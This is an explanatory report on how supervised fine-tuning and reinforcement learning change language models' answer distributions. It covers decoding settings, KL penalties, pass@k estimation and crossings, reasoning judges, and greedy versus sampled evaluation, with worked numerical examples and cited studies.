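# How reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning change the output distributions of language models

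## Background: a language model as a distribution over answers

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of material so that it follows instructions, solves problems or writes in a certain style. Most fine-tuning uses two families of methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of supplied example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores answers that the model writes itself and raises the probability of those that score well.

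SFT and RL change how probable each answer is. Strictly speaking, they don't add or remove possible answers, because the network gives every string of tokens some probability before and after training. This report covers how the two methods redistribute this probability, and whether the fine-tuned model still produces the range of good answers that the base model (the model before the fine-tuning in question) could produce. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters working on mathematics and code, and it may not apply to much larger systems or to other tasks.

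### From tokens to whole answers

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, and y is an answer of T tokens, the last of which is a special end-of-text token. The letter π stands for "policy", the RL term for the model. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

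Any single long answer has a low probability. A 500-token solution in which every token had probability 0.99 would still have a probability of only about 0.7%. It is therefore more useful to consider the total probability of a group of answers. The correct mass is the total probability of all correct answers to a prompt. A mode is a cluster of similar answers that together hold substantial probability, such as all the solutions that use one method. There are far too many possible answers to compute these totals exactly, so researchers estimate them by drawing samples.

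### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

The plainest way to get text out of the model is to draw each token with the probability the model gives it, append it, and repeat until the end token comes up. In practice people usually adjust the probabilities first. The network produces a raw score u for each token, and the temperature τ divides these scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

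If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales. With p = 0.9, the third token in the example is dropped and the other two get probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after finding that plain sampling from GPT-2 produced incoherent text. They attributed this to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together come up too often. They note that lowering the temperature also improves quality but reduces diversity.

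These settings matter when two models are compared, because an experiment measures each model's distribution after the decoding settings have been applied. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used the same settings for the open Olmo 3 models, although the recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used temperature 1.0 for its reasoning evaluations. At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, an answer that needs one very unlikely token can disappear from the samples even though the network gives it a positive probability.

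Greedy decoding, the limit of sampling as the temperature goes to zero, takes the most probable token at every step, so each prompt gives one answer. That answer need not be the most probable one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A leads to two equally likely endings while B leads to only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the answer that starts with B has probability 0.40. Holtzman and colleagues point out that finding the most probable whole answer is intractable for real models.

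Sampling at a low temperature differs from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. In the same example, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them, which raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.69. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling them instead lowers the share of answers that start with A from 0.60 to 0.53.

### The two training objectives

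SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the example answers in a dataset D. RL maximises the expected reward of answers drawn from the model. Written one above the other, much as Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) write them in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, they are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^*) \in D} \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

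θ stands for the network's parameters. In the first line, the answer y* comes from a file that doesn't change as the model does. In the second line, only the prompts come from a file. The answers are rollouts, meaning complete answers sampled from the model during training, so the training text changes with θ. RL researchers call training on samples from the current model "on-policy".

The SFT loss and the RL objective have different optima. The SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the data. If 70% of the example solutions to a quadratic equation factor it and 30% use the formula, the best model does the same. The loss doesn't depend on correctness, so training raises the probability of wrong examples just as it does right ones, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) points out for SFT in general. The RL objective depends only on the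 reward. If an automatic checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward on a prompt is the probability that the model answers correctly. A model that splits its answers between factoring and the formula therefore gets the same expected reward as an equally accurate model that always factors. A method that never appears in the rollouts receives no reward, so training can't reinforce it.

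Some methods fall between SFT and RL. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) classifies fine-tuning methods by where their text comes from, and includes one that is SFT in form but trains on the model's own correct answers, sampled either once before training or repeatedly during it. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the two versions did about equally well early in training, but the version with fresh samples did better later. Whether training is on-policy is thus a separate choice from the form of the loss, which matters when interpreting experiments that compare "SFT" with "RL" and change both at once.

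### The policy gradient and GRPO

The checker returns only a score, so training cannot compute a gradient through it. Policy-gradient methods instead sample answers, score them, and change the parameters to make the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and the tokens of worse-than-expected answers less probable. The size of each change depends on the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops that network and samples a group of answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i is then its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, or $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of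 about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt contribute nothing to the update. Both PPO and GRPO also clip the update, which limits how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability. SFT is equivalent to setting every advantage to 1 and taking the text from the dataset.

### The KL penalty

A model trained on reward alone can drift a long way from where it started, and many recipes therefore charge for the distance. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

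$$\mathrm{KL}(a \parallel b) = \sum_y a(y) \log \frac{a(y)}{b(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The penalised objective is the expected reward minus $\beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is usually the model at the start of RL. In a pipeline with several stages, that model has often already been through SFT, so the penalty does not always pull toward the pretrained model.

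The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Murphy (2025) derives in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, π* multiplies the reference model's probability for every correct answer by the same factor, so the odds between any two correct answers don't change. As β shrinks, π* approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. These results describe the optimum, which a real training run with finite samples may not reach.

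*Tulu 3* (2024), the recipe for a family of open models, reports experiments with β between 0.001 and 0.1. In these experiments, smaller values let the model move further from its starting point, and larger moves typically came with lower average scores across the evaluations. Other recipes omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration, and Karouzos and colleagues report that the RL stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model has none. Without the penalty, the formula for π* no longer applies, and any distribution over correct answers is optimal, however narrow.

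### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, because the average runs over samples from the first one. When a model p is fitted to a target q, the forward KL is KL(q ∥ p) and the reverse KL is KL(p ∥ q). An example with two peaks makes the difference concrete. Let the target put probability 0.5 on factoring, 0.5 on the quadratic formula and nothing on wrong answers, and compare two imperfect models (natural logarithms):

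| Model | Factoring | Formula | Wrong | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Spread | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | infinite |

Forward KL is lower for the spread model, and reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. If the narrow model assigned the formula zero probability, its forward KL would become infinite, while its reverse KL would rise only to 0.69. This is why forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

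Both fine-tuning objectives minimise a KL divergence between the model and a target distribution. The SFT loss equals the forward KL from the data distribution to the model, plus a constant. If a stronger model wrote the data, the target is that teacher's distribution, as *KDRL* (2025) shows. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares this with RL, where maximising the KL-penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to π*.

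Forward and reverse KL both reach zero only when the model equals the target, so a model flexible enough to match the target has the same optimum under either. The difference between the divergences therefore doesn't imply that SFT preserves variety and RL destroys it. In the textbook picture, reverse KL settles on one of two peaks because a single-peaked student is fitted to a two-peaked teacher, as in the illustration in *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026). SFT and RL also have different targets. Forward KL preserves the modes of the dataset, so if every example solution factors the equation, SFT will train the model away from the formula, however often the base model used it.

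Chen and colleagues found that the opposite of the usual intuition can hold. They simulated a target with an old peak, representing what the model already knew, and a new peak, representing a new task. When the model was a single bell curve, learning the new peak made it lose 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two bell curves, it lost 0.12 under forward KL and kept the old peak largely intact under reverse KL. They argue that the second case is closer to a real language model. However, they were studying how models forget old tasks, which is a separate question from how varied the answers to one prompt are.

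### The usual order of training

In *Tulu 3* and the main Olmo 3 models, SFT comes first, then preference training, then RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker marks answers right or wrong. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked the better one. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on such pairs and then use its scores as the reward in RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. The SFT stage is often distillation, meaning SFT on answers written by another, usually stronger model. For example, the SFT stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, according to Karouzos and colleagues.

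The order is a convention. *Olmo 3* (2025) also applied RLVR directly to its base model, in a series called RL-Zero, which shows what RL does without SFT before it. *DeepSeek-V4*, a more recent system, trained a separate expert for each domain with SFT and then GRPO. It then merged more than ten of these experts into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and is trained to match the experts' token probabilities using reverse KL. A released model has therefore often been trained on several objectives in turn, and we can't tell from its final distribution alone which objective caused which change.

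We learn even less about a model's distribution from a single accuracy figure, because very different distributions can produce the same figure. Suppose two fine-tuned models each get 50% of a set of problems right with one sampled answer per problem. One might solve every problem half the time, while the other might always solve half of the problems and never the rest. Given many attempts at each problem, as pass@k allows, the first would solve nearly all of them and the second would still solve only half. Or suppose both models solve a quadratic equation correctly 90% of the time, but one's correct answers are split evenly between factoring and the quadratic formula, while the other's all use factoring. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish these two models, even with unlimited attempts. Which of these differences do SFT and RL produce, and what would an experiment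 have to measure to find them?

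## What pass@k measures and why the curves of two models can cross

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If the model's correct mass on the problem is p, one sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.05, pass@k is 5% at k = 1, 40% at k = 10 and 96% at k = 64. Researchers average pass@k over all problems in a benchmark, so pass@1 is the average accuracy. The formula depends on the model only through p, so pass@k doesn't measure how many different methods the correct answers use.

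### Estimating pass@k from samples

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n answers and count the number c that are correct. The obvious next step is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, show that this gives too low a value on average. They credit the metric itself to earlier work on program synthesis, and estimate it with

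$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of all k-answer subsets of the n answers that contain no correct answer. Each subset is a sample of k independent answers, so the estimate is right on average. Suppose 2 of 256 answers are correct and k = 64. The probability that a random subset of 64 misses both is (192/256) × (191/255) ≈ 0.56, so the estimate is 0.44. Putting 2/256 into the first formula gives only 0.39.

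### Why the curves can cross

In a hypothetical benchmark of two problems, the base model solves the first with probability 0.40 and the second with probability 0.05. The tuned model's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.001.

| k | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.225 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Tuned model | 0.476 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The tuned model is more than twice as accurate as the base model with one sample, but it falls behind at k = 4. It solves the first problem almost every time, so further attempts there add little. On the second problem, it would need about 3,300 samples to match the base model's success rate with 64. Yue and colleagues reported such crossings between base models and their RL-trained versions, which started the debate discussed in a later section.

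The curves can cross because 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p when k is at least 2, rising steeply near zero and then flattening. Its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which at k = 64 is 64 when p = 0, about 2.5 when p = 0.05, and practically zero when p = 0.40. By Jensen's inequality, pass@k for a given average accuracy is therefore highest when the model has the same success rate on every problem. Raising the higher of two success rates and lowering the other by the same amount always reduces pass@k. The curves cross when a rise in average accuracy outweighs this loss at small k but not at large k. Any training that makes success rates more uneven can have this effect, not only RL.

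Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, make the same point with a measure they call Cover@τ, the fraction of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 64, about 96% of the weight falls on values of τ below 5%, so comparing two models at large k mostly means comparing how many problems each can solve, even if only rarely. In their tests on five mathematical tasks unlike the training problems, RL with GRPO raised the share of problems solved at least 20% of the time from 14.9% to 22.7%. It also raised the share solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%, an improvement that would barely affect pass@k at large k.

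Real training does make success rates more uneven across problems. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after RL on two problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The original model solved each problem in 14 of 128 samples. After RL, the model solved one in 105 of 128 samples and the other in none. The result was the same in each half of the samples, which rules out chance. Across the model pairs Yang studied, performance on hard problems improved on average. The drop in pass@k at large k came from the 2–3% of problems that the original model could solve and the tuned model no longer did, usually because the tuned model kept giving the same wrong answer.

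### Telling a real crossing from noise

Most published crossings are judged by eye, from two plotted lines changing places. Yang points out that separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing, because neighbouring points on a curve use the same samples and share nearly the same errors. He instead takes the difference between the two models' pass@k on the same problems and computes a confidence band for the whole difference curve at once. He counts a crossing only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

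He tested nine public RL-trained models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met this criterion, by a narrow margin, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. The curves of all four visibly crossed, between k = 25 and k = 74, but three did not meet the criterion. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 fresh competition problems, however, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed a real crossing. One gained 7.6 percentage points at k = 1 and lost 2.0 at k = 128, and the other gained 11.4 and lost 2.1. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss at any k up to 128.

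Failing the test does not show that the curves never cross. Yang estimates that one of his comparisons, with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem from each model, had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss that his fitted model implied. Adding problems helps much more than adding samples, because extra samples don't reduce the variation between problems. In another comparison, with about a million answers in total, the chance of detecting a loss was 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model, but 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 samples. Researchers usually combine a year's two AIME papers into a set of only 30 problems, so one problem can move pass@k by 3.3 points.

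Estimates are noisiest for the problems that matter most at large k. If a model fails a problem in all 256 samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on p, its success probability per sample, is still about 1.2%. If p were exactly 1%, the model would fail all 256 times about 8% of the time. A single success is also weak evidence. For a problem with p = 0.004, exactly one of two identical copies of a model would solve it within 256 attempts about 46% of the time. Lists of problems that one model "can" solve and another "cannot" therefore contain some differences due to chance alone.

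How researchers select problems can make this worse. If they pick problems that the base model solved at least once and then score the base model on the same samples, it gets 100% by construction, and the tuned model can only tie or lose. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, avoids this by using one set of base-model samples to sort problems by difficulty and a separate set to measure pass@k.

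### Lucky guesses and bad reasoning

A checker that compares only the final answer accepts correct guesses. Dragoi and colleagues studied a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 values. Guessing uniformly among 30 values would give a pass@64 of 89%, and the base model reached a pass@k of 1 within 8,192 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would reach only 6% at k = 64 but 64% at k = 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, and a few plausible values may be much more likely than the rest. Guessing is much less of a problem for code, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

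To deal with this, Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed CoT-pass@k in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning before the answer. The estimator is the same, except that c counts only correct answers whose reasoning is also accepted by a second language model, the judge. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RL. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RL-trained model stayed ahead on CoT-pass@k at every k up to 1,024. They concluded that many of the base model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

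The gap was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model already solved most problems within a few attempts. RL did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested few RL-trained models and relied on a judge with 8 billion parameters. They ran the judge several times on each answer and reported results under three voting rules, but repeated votes don't correct errors the judge makes consistently.

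Yue and colleagues had checked reasoning by hand and reached a different conclusion. For problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, they looked for at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. The base model produced one for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 5 of 6 AIME problems, while the RL-trained model did so for 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. The two findings are partly compatible, because most of a model's correct answers to a problem can come from bad reasoning even if one is sound. But six AIME problems are too few to resolve the disagreement.

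A more serious objection is that the judge often misses errors in the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of the reasoning. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. It still accepted 71% when the reasoning was left alone but the final answer was replaced with a wrong one. Two larger judges rejected most of the wrong final answers, but they missed the altered numbers just as often.

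Changing one number is a mild corruption, and a judge that overlooks it might still notice an argument that makes no sense. The judges did reject many answers from older models. Under the main judge, the average gap between pass@64 and CoT-pass@64 was 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, but only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. CoT-pass@k therefore separates some models, but it is unclear whether the judge is responding to the logic or to something else, such as the length or style of the answer. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) takes some precautions against this by calibrating the judge on 150 correct answers to easier problems in each test condition and repeating the judging with a second model.

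### Settings that move the curve

The token limit can decide the result. If a model reaches the limit before it states an answer, the checker marks the attempt wrong. Yang tested one RL-trained model against its starting model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Token limit | Cut off: starting model | Cut off: RL-trained model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossing |
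| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible crossing, not statistically supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Statistically supported crossing |

Here the short limit hid the crossing by lowering the starting model's scores. On code problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens had the opposite bias because it cut off more of the RL-trained models' answers, which put them below the starting model at every k up to 64. Changing the limit can shift pass@k by far more than the differences under study. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised it from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens on a set of English AIME problems, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%.

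Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, and the best temperature can change with k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a larger set of attempts benefits more from variety. When two models are compared, a single temperature may suit one better than the other, so it is safer to try several for each model and each k.

The prompt and the rules for extracting an answer affect base models most, since nobody has trained them to follow a format. One small base model in Yang's tests failed to finish 78% of its answers, and its RL-trained version stayed ahead at every k up to 128. Part of that lead probably reflects learning to stop and state an answer. In many newer models, the prompt can also switch on a "thinking" mode, which can change the apparent benefit of RL. In one robustness check in *Steepest Paths First*, a model with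 thinking off solved 5 of 50 hard problems on CoT-pass@192 before RL and 26 after, a gain of 21. With thinking on, it solved 25 before RL and 30 after, a gain of 5.

The choice of benchmark also limits what a curve can show. If both models solve every problem at least 5% of the time, both score at least 96% at k = 64, which leaves almost no room for a difference between them. A benchmark therefore needs problems that the base model can solve, but only rarely.

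### What pass@k is for

When an automatic checker is available at the time of use, pass@k is the share of problems a user can expect to solve by drawing k samples. Chen and colleagues describe it as generating k programs and letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best one. Their Codex-S model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples and the tests. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of repeated sampling depended on having the tests.

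Yue and colleagues instead use pass@k to probe which problems a model can solve at all, and say they are not measuring practical utility. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends this use to models that call tools by adding a second budget, T, for the number of interaction rounds. When T = 0, the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that average pass@k can fall even when a model solves new problems, because it stops solving a larger number of others. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can shrink either because a model commits to one answer per problem or because it becomes reliably correct by many different methods.

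Since pass@k measures something useful, it might seem natural to train on it directly. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues against this. For a single problem, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, p$$

The gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by a positive number, so it points in the same direction. The multiplier is close to zero when p is close to 1, so learning stops. It is large when p is close to zero, but the model then rarely samples a correct answer to estimate the gradient from. At k = 64 and p = 0.001, the multiplier is about 60, yet a group of 8 rollouts contains a correct answer less than 1% of the time. Yu concludes that pass@k is useful for diagnosis, and that training should encourage exploration by other means.

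The result about direction holds for each problem separately. Over a whole training set, the multipliers differ between problems, so the total gradient can point in a different direction, with more weight on hard problems and less on those the model already solves fairly often. This can lower pass@1. In *Why Pass@k Optimization Can Degrade Pass@1*, Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) cite a recurring pattern in earlier work, where methods that optimise pass@k improve it but make pass@1 worse. However, *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that exploration kept improving during training and that the benefits could carry over to pass@1. Yu's paper is theoretical and includes no training runs. It explains why the signal is weak on very hard problems, but does not rule out gains on problems the model sometimes solves.

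## What greedy decoding hides

Measuring pass@k takes many samples per problem. Many experiments use greedy decoding instead because it needs only one and is easy to repeat. But two models with very different distributions can give the same greedy answers, and two models with similar distributions can give different ones.

### Only the top-ranked token counts

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so its answer depends only on which token ranks first at each step along a single path. The answer stays the same if training raises a top-ranked token's probability from 0.35 to 0.99, reorders the tokens below it, or changes what follows a token that greedy decoding doesn't choose. Any change that preserves the ranking of tokens at every step, such as a change of temperature, therefore leaves greedy accuracy the same.

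Greedy accuracy can also exaggerate a small change. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. If training swaps the two probabilities, greedy accuracy on this problem rises from 0 to 100%, while pass@1 rises by only two percentage points.

A few tokens can greatly affect accuracy. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), 25 training steps of GRPO raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 9.4% to 63.4%. Another method reached 63.6% by updating only about 40 tokens per step, at points where the answer could branch. Of the answers that the second method corrected, 38% diverged from the original within the first tenth of the text. Mostly, the new opening tokens stopped the model from repeating the problem.

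### A worked example

Two prompts might each have three possible answers, all one token long. On prompt 1, the correct answer has probability 0.40 and two wrong answers have 0.30 each. On prompt 2, a wrong answer has 0.45, the correct one 0.30 and another wrong one 0.25. Raising every probability to the 8th power and rescaling each distribution to sum to 1 sharpens both distributions. The correct answer's probability then rises from 0.40 to 0.83 on prompt 1 and falls from 0.30 to 0.04 on prompt 2.

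| Model | Greedy accuracy | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 0.35 | 0.998 |
| Sharpened (8th power) | 50% | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Limit of ever higher powers | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Greedy accuracy stays at 50% at every power, because the top-ranked answer is always right on prompt 1 and wrong on prompt 2. Meanwhile, pass@1 improves and pass@16 gets much worse. Someone who looked only at greedy accuracy would miss both changes. Majority voting over many samples, which a later section covers for Olmo 3, would hide them too, because it also returns the most probable final answer.

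For single-token answers, raising probabilities to the 8th power is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/8. Sampling the sharpened model at temperature 8 would therefore recover the original distribution exactly, including the original chance of solving prompt 2. If we compared the two models only at temperature 1, the sharpened one would seem to have lost the ability to solve that prompt.

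### The greedy answer and the most probable answer

With longer answers, greedy decoding may not produce the most probable one, as the two-branch example in the background section showed. The same numbers fit prompt 1 if its two wrong answers both start with token A, which has probability 0.60, and the correct answer starts with token B, which has probability 0.40. Greedy decoding then starts with A and gets the problem wrong, although the correct answer is the most probable of the three.

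Raising the probabilities of the whole answers to the 8th power and renormalizing lowers the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.17, so greedy decoding starts with B and gets the problem right. This reverses the ranking of the first tokens while preserving the ranking of the whole answers. Any power above log 2 / log(4/3), or about 2.4, causes the switch. A change that preserves the ranking of tokens therefore leaves greedy accuracy the same, but one that preserves only the ranking of whole answers can alter it.

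In this version, sharpening would raise greedy accuracy on the two prompts from 0 to 50% without using any information about which answers were correct. A gain in greedy accuracy therefore doesn't prove that training moved probability specifically toward correct answers. Power sampling, covered in a later section, applies this kind of sharpening to a base model's whole answers without any training.

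Even an exact search for the most probable answer could return a wrong one. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a passage with high probability under the distribution of written text is typical but not necessarily correct.

### When sampling makes a base model look weak

The opposite error is to sample every model at temperature 1 and attribute the whole difference in accuracy to what RL taught. A long answer sampled this way has many chances to go wrong. If each of 500 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being an error that ruins the answer, only 61% of answers avoid one. Greedy decoding never picks such unlikely tokens, so a base model may do much better with it.

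*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) measured both. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic task in which the model filters and transforms a range of integers, then reports a count, sum or similar result. The experiments compared GRPO with SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled once before training. Each method was run on three sets of training problems, so the results below are given as ranges.

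| Model | Greedy accuracy | Average sampled accuracy, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| SFT on its own correct answers | 65.9–69.6% | 51.2–54.4% |
| GRPO, reward for stating an answer | 63.7% | 60.3% |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 74.3–78.8% | 70.1–77.1% |

GRPO with the correctness reward gained 7 to 12 points under greedy decoding and 28 to 35 points under sampling. People who sample at temperature 1 get the larger benefit, but those who could have used greedy decoding with the base model get only the smaller one.

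SFT raised sampled accuracy by 9 to 12 points but barely changed greedy accuracy. This would happen if SFT mostly made the top-ranked tokens more probable, but greedy accuracy could also stay about the same if gains on some problems offset losses on others. The third row is a control in which GRPO rewarded any answer that the model finished and stated explicitly, right or wrong. This raised sampled accuracy by 18 points and lowered greedy accuracy by almost 4. Chaudhry concludes that formatting alone could plausibly explain a gain in sampled accuracy. The experiment covers one task and one model, with three training runs for each method on each set of problems and only one for the control.

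### When greedy decoding makes a model look weak

Models that write long chains of reasoning often do worse under greedy decoding than under sampling, because they get stuck in loops. Once a model has repeated a passage a few times, the next token of that passage can become the most probable one, so greedy decoding keeps repeating it. Sampling can break the loop by picking a different token.

In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same models with greedy decoding and with sampling on six mathematics benchmarks. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model. The sampled scores average four answers per problem at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

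| Model | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B before RL | 53.6% | 38.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B after RL on the full dataset | 56.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before RL | 19.9% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after RL on the full dataset | 40.1% | 41.8% |

RL raised the distilled model's score by 3.0 points with sampling and 7.4 with greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues report that the model's sampled and greedy scores differ by 12 to 18 points. That is true of most versions they trained, but the scores of the version in the table differ by only 10.5. They attribute the difference to repetition. On one set of training problems, 22.5% of the model's greedy answers ended in a word-for-word loop. Part of the difference may instead come from the token limit, which was 32,768 for sampled answers and 12,288 for greedy ones.

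Greedy scores also varied more between training runs. For one of the methods, the standard deviation across training seeds was 0.7 points with sampling and 9.6 points with greedy decoding. A difference of a few points between greedy scores from single runs would therefore mean little here.

*Beyond Sharpening* reports a similar gap for the distilled model on another problem set, with 61.7% accuracy under greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6. GRPO appeared to improve this model by 1.0 to 5.5 points, but the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points when the evaluation forced an answer at the token limit, so most of the gain came from finishing within the limit. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy was much lower with greedy decoding (12.7%) than with sampling (31.5%), whereas Jiang and colleagues found it slightly higher with greedy decoding. The direction of the gap can therefore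 depend on the benchmark and the set-up.

### When sampling includes a search

"Sampling" sometimes includes choosing the best of several random draws. *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reproduce a given 3D shape by writing a computer-aided design program, one operation at a time. It compares the model after SFT with the same model after further RL. In the sampled condition, the system draws 12 candidates for each operation at temperature 1, runs them all and keeps the one whose result best overlaps the target shape. This selection would also be possible in real use, because the target shape is the model's input.

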